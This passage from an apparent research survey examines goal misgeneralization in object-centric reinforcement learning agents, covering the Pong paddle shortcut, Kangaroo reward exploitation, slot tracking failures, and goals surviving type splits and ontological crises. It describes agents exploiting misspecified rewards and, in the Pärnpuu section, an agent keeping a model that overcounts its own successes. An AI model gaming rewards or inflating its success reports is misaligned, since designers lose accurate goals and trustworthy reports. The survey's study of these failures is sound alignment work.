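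Deleting an object works only if someone knows that the agent doesn't need it. A person playing *Pong* might look at the opponent's paddle to decide where to aim, and the repaired agent can't. The researchers also added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. This made winning shots about 2.7 times as frequent for an untrained agent, and the trained agents didn't rely on the opponent even though they could see it. But a person still had to decide that the ball was the important object.

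It is debatable whether this is goal misgeneralization. Delfosse and colleagues treat it as a case of an agent pursuing a side goal. Langosco and colleagues' definition, though, requires the agent to remain competent at something, and this agent played no better than chance with the opponent hidden. It may have had the right goal, returning the ball, and used the wrong evidence to locate it. If so, the agent still failed to connect its behavior to the right object, but a better reward rule wouldn't help, because the problem is that it locates the ball by looking at a paddle.

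### When the reward names the wrong thing

In the Atari game *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. Agents tend to stay on the bottom floor because they can earn more points by punching monkeys than by climbing. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this kind of problem from goal misgeneralization because the agent scores well on the reward it received. Better generalization wouldn't help because the fault is in the reward itself, and a better planner would presumably just earn more points by punching monkeys.

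Delfosse and colleagues again used the object descriptions to correct the agent. They added a reward that they describe as being for progress toward the joey, and with it the agent completed the level. But the code they published for this reward doesn't use the joey's position. It rewards moving left on some floors, right on the others and upward anywhere, which is the route to the joey in this level. The new reward is a more accurate stand-in for the goal than the one it replaced, but if someone moved the joey to the bottom floor, it would still lead the agent to the top.

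A reward defined in terms of objects can easily go wrong, as it did in the game *Skiing*. The game gives a large bonus for passing between pairs of flags, but only at the end, so an agent has trouble learning what earned it. The researchers added a reward based on the skier's distance from the two nearest flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. After they added another reward for speed, it skied through. Although the original reward rule was short and referred to the right objects, the researchers discovered the mistake only by watching the agent.

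The "guided" SCoBots in this table are the ones whose inputs people had pruned. In *Kangaroo* and *Skiing*, they also received the extra rewards. All the agents trained on 20 million frames.

| Average score | Pixel-based agent | Unguided SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| *Kangaroo* | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| *Skiing* | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
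| *Boxing* | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |

The scores for *Pong* do not show that the unguided agent was watching the wrong paddle. In *Kangaroo*, the unguided SCoBot came close to the human score without completing the level. In *Boxing*, people guided the agent by removing the objects' previous positions, along with colors and several relations, and it did considerably worse than the agent that received everything. They may have removed information it needed.

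### Easier games, lower scores

The hidden and frozen opponents belong to HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues used it to test many more agents and games. Most of their changes make a game simpler, so added difficulty can't explain a lower score. If an agent had learned to return the ball, an opponent that stands still should make the game easier.

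People coped with the changes much better than the agents did. Agents that received objects instead of pixels also performed worse after the changes, so object-centric input alone did not prevent shortcuts.

SCoBots' scores on such tests may depend on human intervention as well as on the agents' structure. If the SCoBots in this comparison had inputs like those of the guided agents from 2024, people had already removed some of the shortcuts that the test was designed to find. The invisible-opponent test is a cleaner comparison because the SCoBots in it had unpruned inputs. They fell to the level of random play, as the pixel-based agents did.

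A lower score on a simplified game also doesn't show by itself why an agent did worse. The agent may be pursuing the wrong object, finding the right object by an unreliable clue, or doing worse because the screen looks unfamiliar to it. In the *Pong* case, the tree explained the drop and the altered game confirmed the explanation. If a pixel-based agent's score had dropped in the same way, the researchers would have had to guess why.

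### Agents that plan

None of the agents in the CoinRun and *Pong* experiments plans with a world model. Could planning prevent these mistakes?

There is some reason to think it would help with the paddle. A planner that predicts the ball's path from the ball's own position and speed doesn't need the opponent's paddle to find it. The tool that Dillies and colleagues introduced in 2025, the Causal Object-centric Model Extraction Tool (COMET, unrelated to the tree-search agent of the same name), produces models that could be used in this way. It works on simulated games whose memory a program can read:

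1. It records play, detects the objects on the screen and searches for short equations that link their properties to values in memory. For example, the ball's height might equal one stored number minus 14.
2. It searches for equations that predict how each of those numbers changes. If an equation contains a new number, such as the ball's vertical speed, the tool looks for that number's equation as well.
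3. A language model labels the numbers with their probable meanings.

The tool correctly found the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds in *Pong* from a single game of about 8,000 steps played by a person. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a road with ten cars, it also found the counters that make some cars move only every third or fourth frame. The researchers checked some of these results by changing the game's memory. For example, setting the ball's horizontal speed to zero made the ball move straight up or down.

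The tool's mistaken rule that the opponent's paddle has the same vertical speed as the ball might do little harm to a planner. If the opponent froze, the planner would predict the paddle's movement wrongly, but it would still predict the ball from the ball's own speed, so it could still return the ball. A model that instead predicted the ball from the paddle would mislead a planner just as the shortcut misled the SCoBots.

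Dillies and colleagues say that models of this kind reduce the danger of shortcuts, but they didn't test this by having an agent plan with one. Their models also aren't typed, because the tool looks for a separate equation for each number in memory, so what it learns about one car in *Freeway* isn't a rule for cars in general. The tool can be used only where the state of the world can be read from a computer's memory.

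*Better Slots, Better Worlds*, a 2026 study of object-centric world models, varied how well the slots matched objects and measured how well an agent could plan from images. Planning was more successful with better slots, up to a point where further improvement made little difference. An agent with good slots also handled unfamiliar conditions better than one using LeWM, a world model that represents the scene as a whole. But DINO-WM, which has no slots and uses similar pretrained visual features, was about as robust. The robustness may therefore come largely from the features.

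*AnyGoal* (2026) presents a benchmark that changes the agent's goal. In the standard Push-T task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block. The benchmark adds Avoid-T, which requires only ordinary two-dimensional movement, with states and actions that are each familiar from training. A world model trained on Push-T still performed poorly on Avoid-T, and several families of world models failed similarly in other environments.

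These failures weaken one of the main arguments for planning, that an agent can keep its model and swap the goal. This works only if the model predicts well in the situations the new goal leads to. A model trained on experts pushing a block probably had few training examples of an agent steering around it. An agent using that model might push the block when it should avoid it, which could look like goal misgeneralization even if the agent's goal is correct and the model's predictions are wrong.

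Neither study tests whether a planner that learns its own rewards attaches them to the right object. Kansky and colleagues' brick-color test came closer, but color was the only reliable guide to reward in its training levels. CoinRun would be a harder test for a typed planner. The agent would learn a reward rule in levels where the coin is always next to the end wall. An observer would read that rule before the coin was moved, and could predict the failure if the rule mentioned the wall. The observer would also need to compare the rule with the agent's later behavior, because the CoinRun agent's critic assigned high value to the wall while its policy went straight through it.

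## Keeping a goal on its target when objects or types change

An observer can read an agent's reward rule to learn what the goal refers to at that moment. Even if nobody edits the rule, the goal can later stop referring to its target because the agent may lose track of an object, revise its types or replace its whole ontology. Researchers have measured how often video models lose track of objects, but there is very little evidence on what happens to a goal when a model revises its types.

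### Objects that disappear and come back

Carrying slots over from one frame to the next works while an object stays in view, but when something hides the object, the averaging step in slot attention overwrites its slot with features of other things. Suppose a key goes behind a wall, and its slot gets a 1 percent share of each of ten wall features. The shares add up to only 0.1, but slot attention divides by that sum, so the wall features update the slot at full strength and it comes to represent the wall instead of the key.

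Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, show this happening to a kayaker behind a capsized kayak. The kayaker's slot drifts to the hull, and a different slot picks up the kayaker afterwards. Their remedy gives each slot a learned activation score α between 0 and 1:

new slot = α × (result of slot attention) + (1 − α) × (old slot).

If α is close to 0, the slot keeps its old contents and contributes less to the reconstructed image. Without this reduction, training would push a hidden object's slot to help reconstruct whatever is visible.

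On OVIS, a set of crowded real videos, TSA scored 36.2 out of 100 on a measure of how well a method finds objects and keeps track of their identities. The best earlier method scored 8.1. In a single run, TSA's score fell from 36.6 on objects that never disappeared to 23.7 on those that vanished for more than 20 frames.

*iSEE* reports a more direct measure: how often an object returns to its own slot after an occlusion. The method compares the attention a slot receives with that slot's previous maximum. When attention falls far enough below that maximum, the method freezes the slot's description of the object's appearance but keeps updating its position. If a cone covers an object and carries it away, the method follows the cone. It learns this without labels, only from where objects reappear.

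The table compares iSEE with SlotContrast, the slot model it builds on, and with a tracker trained on labeled boxes and identities. The videos are computer-generated.

| Object back in its own slot (percent) | Hidden 0.2–1 s | 1–2.1 s | 2.1–4.2 s | Over 4.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast, fixed camera | 63.4 | 27.3 | 20.4 | 23.9 |
| iSEE, fixed camera | 95.1 | 86.4 | 91.8 | 77.5 |
| Labeled tracker, fixed camera | 90.2 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 88.7 |
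| SlotContrast, moving camera | 30.2 | 11.7 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| iSEE, moving camera | 82.0 | 81.7 | 75.8 | 64.2 |
| Labeled tracker, moving camera | 95.0 | 90.0 | 77.3 | 69.5 |

Real video is harder. When cars passed behind other road users, iSEE returned them to their slots 48.4 percent of the time, compared with 29.0 percent for SlotContrast and 87.1 percent for the labeled tracker. Errors also add up when an object disappears repeatedly. With the fixed camera, iSEE's overall rate is 86 percent, so if each return were independent, an object that disappeared five times would come back to the right slot every time in 47 percent of cases.

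Storing identity separately from appearance may help, but other changes can help too. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) tests such a method on 53 synthetic clips in which an object vanishes completely and returns. The method scored 71.3 for grouping objects consistently over a whole clip, compared with 47.4 for SlotContrast and 69.1 for RandSF.Q, an earlier method that improves how slots carry over between frames.

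Some published error rates look much lower. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020) gives identity-switch rates of 0.2 to 0.7 percent for a model called ViMON on simple synthetic videos. However, a standard tracking score counts a switch only at the moment it happens. *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023) gives the formula

accuracy = 1 − (misses + false detections + switches) / (true object positions).

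If two coins trade slots after frame 100 of a 1,000-frame video and the model makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is 99.9 percent, because the trade counts as only two switches among 2,000 positions. But an agent whose goal is to touch one of those coins targets the wrong coin for the remaining 900 frames.

In real videos a tracker may also switch many times. *3D-Aware Instance Segmentation and Tracking in Egocentric Videos* (2024) reports that an existing tracker, DEVA, averaged 27.21 switches for knives in first-person videos. Taking the scene's three-dimensional layout into account reduced the average to 5.29.

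### What a swap does to a goal

If a gem trades slots with another object, a goal about that particular gem will point to the wrong object. The goal "touch any gem" is safer because it doesn't depend on which gem is in which slot. If the gem in slot 4 trades slots with a rock, a model that infers type from a slot's current contents will still recognize the rock, but one that permanently assigned the type "gem" to slot 4 will send the agent to the rock.

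Goals that involve counting can fail even without a swap. If a gem disappears and returns in a new slot, an agent with the goal "collect every gem" may count it twice and keep looking for a gem that doesn't exist.

In some planners, the goal depends on matching slots by similarity. The agent in *Slot-MPC* receives its goal as a picture, which it divides into slots. Slots have no fixed order, so the planner pairs predicted slots with goal slots to minimize the total distance between pairs.

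Matching objects by the smallest total distance could pair the wrong ones. Suppose each cube is described by its position and shade. A bright red cube is at (0, 1.0) and a dark red one at (10, 0.8), and the goal picture shows them with their positions swapped. Pairing each cube with itself gives a total distance of 20, while pairing each with the other gives only 0.4. The planner would choose the second pairing and treat the goal as almost reached before anything had moved. Real slots in this system contain 128 learned numbers, and shade may affect the distance more there, so it's unclear how common such mistakes are.

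A system can also turn a goal about any object of a kind into a goal about one specific object. The prompt in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) instructs a language model to keep its goals for a whole episode and to "anchor" a generic goal to a specific object once it observes one. "Bring a mug" would then become "bring this mug". Anchoring stops the agent from switching between mugs, but if this mug breaks, another may no longer satisfy the goal.

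### When a model splits gems into two types

A goal that refers to a type of object, rather than to one particular object, depends on how the model classifies objects. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each gem it collects, and its model has a single type, "gem", based on 12 stones. The agent then finds that four of them shatter when dropped, so the model splits the type into hard stones (eight examples) and brittle stones (four). The ontology error that Courtis and colleagues track can indicate that a type needs splitting, but it doesn't determine which of the new types the goal should apply to.

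The agent now has time to visit only one of two rooms. The left room has five brittle stones and the right room has three hard ones.

| How the goal carries over | Room the agent visits | Gems collected if brittle stones count | Gems collected if only hard stones count |
|---|---|---|---|
| To both types | Left | 5 | 0 |
| To the closer match | Right | 3 | 3 |
| By asking a person | Depends on the answer | 5 | 3 |

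Passing the goal to both types preserves the old goal exactly, since the same 12 stones count toward it before and after the split. It also preserves any mistake in the old goal, so if the designer never wanted glass, the agent will keep collecting it.

If the goal follows whichever new type is the closer match to the old one, the result depends on which stones the agent happened to see, not on what the designer wanted. Suppose the old type was described by the average of its 12 examples, eight hard and four brittle. That average lies a third of the way from the typical hard stone to the typical brittle one, so the goal stays with the hard type. If the agent had started with eight brittle stones and four hard ones, the same rule would have kept the brittle type.

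Asking takes a person's time, so it helps to estimate how much an answer would improve the result. Let p be the probability that brittle stones count. Without asking, the agent can expect 5p gems from the left room or 3 from the right one. If it asks, it can expect 5p + 3(1 − p). Asking therefore raises the expected number of gems from 3 to 4 when p = 0.5, but only from 4.5 to 4.8 when p = 0.9.

Arbital also recommends asking the person which interpretation they meant instead of optimizing for a weighted mix, especially when the interpretations lead to different plans. The agent could wait to ask if both kinds of stone were in the same room. The person also has to understand the question, which they probably would if the agent showed them a photograph of a shattered stone, but not if it asked "Does type 47 count?"

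Merging types is harder to repair because it discards information. If the model put 8 gems and 20 glass beads into one type because they move alike, no rule in the new model could pick out the gems, and the agent would collect all 28 objects. The designer could prevent this by making the model keep every distinction that a goal uses, even one that doesn't improve its predictions.

A model can also change a single object's type. This may correct an earlier mistake or create a new one, as when AXIOM gave the recolored bomber the bucket's type.

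### A corridor with an extra square

Splitting a type leaves most of the model unchanged, but an agent may also replace its model altogether. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it faces an ontological crisis, in which its goal has no clear meaning until something translates it into the new model's terms.

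The proposed translation works for two models with finitely many states and the same actions and sensor signals. It uses a map φ(s′ | s), the probability that state s in the new model corresponds to state s′ in the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of its old counterparts:

U_new(s) = Σ_{s′} φ(s′ | s) U_old(s′).

To find φ, a program also looks for a second map, from the old model to the new one. It then tests how well the old model can stand in for the new:

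1. It translates a new state into the old model.
2. It uses the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. It translates that prediction back.
4. It compares the result with the new model's own prediction.

The program runs the same test in the other direction and also compares the sensor signals that the two models predict. It measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

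In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best pair of maps between the old and new models, from ten runs, matched each end with the same end, so the goal stayed at the right-hand end. The second new square matched the second old one, and the fourth matched the third. The middle square corresponded about equally to the two old middle squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496.

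The map also gives sensible results for a more gradual goal. If the old squares had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

However, this goal is easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end. The maps depend only on what the two models predict, so if swapping two old states would leave every prediction unchanged, the method can't determine which one the goal was about. For example, an agent that wanted one of two identical gems could end up wanting the other.

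De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Even the corridor search got stuck on several inferior solutions. In the grid game with keys and a door, just adding a second wall to a model with one wall and one key would require a φ with about 16.5 trillion numbers. A map between types would be tiny by comparison, but de Blanc leaves open the problem of efficient maps between larger, structured models, as well as continuous models and changes to the agent's sensors.

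### Diamonds after nuclear physics

Arbital describes an agent that wants diamonds and models atoms as indivisible. When experiments reveal that atoms have parts, the sensible response is to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and its electrons. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding".

An agent that can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms can't do this. Its simplest explanation of the experiments may be that a gigantic computer, itself made of such atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation.

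Even a successful redefinition can leave open questions that didn't arise under the old goal. Carbon-12 and carbon-14 both have six protons and form the same bonds, but carbon-14 has two more neutrons. The old goal doesn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. As in the gem problem, one old type corresponds to two new ones. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where redrawing the category is partly a decision about what to value.

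According to Arbital, such problems will probably appear long before an agent discovers new physics, because a learner may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. One suggestion is to write a program that finds diamonds in the model by their structure, and run it again after every update. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proposed defining a goal by specifications that match objects in a learned model. A search by structure would still work if an update changed only names, but it would fail if the update also changed the terms in the specification, such as "bonded to".

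A commenter on the Arbital article objects that the problem comes from writing the goal directly into a hand-chosen model. If an agent had learned the meaning of "programmer" from its perceptions, its understanding of the word would adjust as it learned more physics. This seems right for many ordinary revisions, but an agent that learned "gem" from 12 stones still couldn't tell whether the brittle ones were supposed to count. Relying on perceptions also brings back the pointers problem.

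### Which changes of detail are easy?

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that researchers should divide the problem into parts because some are much easier than others. One part is granularity, or how much detail a model uses to describe the same things. Another is context. For example, an agent that drives people to work might learn how large the universe is, and its task might then start to look insignificant.

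Granularity is easy only in some cases. Pärnpuu distinguishes three:

- In a simple reduction, a "bridge law" connects each old concept with a new one. Replacing "carbon atom" with a description of its parts is roughly of this kind, if isotopes don't matter.
- In multiple realizability, one old concept corresponds to many different arrangements. Two people can both be in pain even though their brain activity differs, so an agent that wants to reduce pain can't look for a single pattern.
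- In incommensurability, the old concept has no direct equivalent. Both Newton's and Einstein's theories use the word "mass", but it doesn't mean the same thing in each. Pärnpuu considers this the hardest case of all.

So more detail doesn't by itself make a goal easy to translate. What matters is whether someone can state the bridge law.

Pärnpuu suggests that when the environmental context changes, the agent should compare its success rate under the old and new models and keep the model with the higher rate. This is risky because the agent may choose a model that overcounts its successes. In the gem example, the agent would count 12 successes under a model that treats glass as gems but eight under a stricter model, so it would keep the first. Pärnpuu acknowledges that a skewed evaluation could still produce results that look normal.

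### What templates add and what they cost

A typed model can list its own changes. After the split, the list might show that "gem" was removed, "hard stone" and "brittle stone" were added, and eight examples moved to one new type and four to the other. A program could compare this list with the types in the agent's reward rule and stop the agent whenever an update affects one of them. Further training of an untyped neural network may slightly change millions of numbers, with no list showing which of them matter to the goal.

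Having people review a list of changes to the model's stored types works only if they can keep up. Arbital considers this possible if programmers can read updates quickly enough, or if routine updates leave certain parts of the model alone. The list also leaves out changes to anything other than the stored types. If the vision system starts classifying rocks as gems, the template for gems stays the same, so the list is empty.

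The drawback of templates is that one error can affect many objects. Suppose an agent judges 20 gems separately, with a 5 percent chance of error for each. It will get 19 right on average, and the chance of getting all 20 wrong is negligible. If it relies on one template with a 5 percent chance of being wrong, it also gets 19 right on average, but one time in 20 it is wrong about every gem. But a person who notices the mistake can correct all 20 judgments with one edit to the template.

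### Tests of stability

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* reports that every planner it tested on Push-T had trouble with a new background, and all of them failed when the objects changed shape. These scores can't show whether a goal lost its target, because a block with a new shape also moves differently when the agent pushes it.

The study found a correlation of 0.96 between slot quality and planning performance on Push-T, which makes the tracking results relevant to agents. A more direct test would give an agent a goal about one of several similar objects, hide the objects or let them cross paths, and record which one the agent goes to. The tracking experiments hide objects but don't include an agent with such a goal.

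For revisions of types, a simple measure would be the overlap between the objects a goal picks out and the objects people intended:

overlap = (objects in both sets) / (objects in either set).

In the gem example, if people wanted only the hard stones, passing the goal to both types scores 8/12, or 0.67, and passing it only to the closer match scores 1. If people wanted all 12, the scores are reversed. Comparing the new goal only with the old one would always favor passing the goal to both types.

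Arbital proposes a test that comes closer to an ontological crisis. An agent would learn a model of a small environment, and its goal would concern something that affects its sensors only indirectly. A program would find the target in the learned model. New information would then change the model, and researchers would check whether the agent's goal still referred to the same target. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published. OPINE-World would be convenient for a first version because it already revises its types during play. It also stores its win condition as a program, so researchers could record which objects satisfy the condition before and after each revision.
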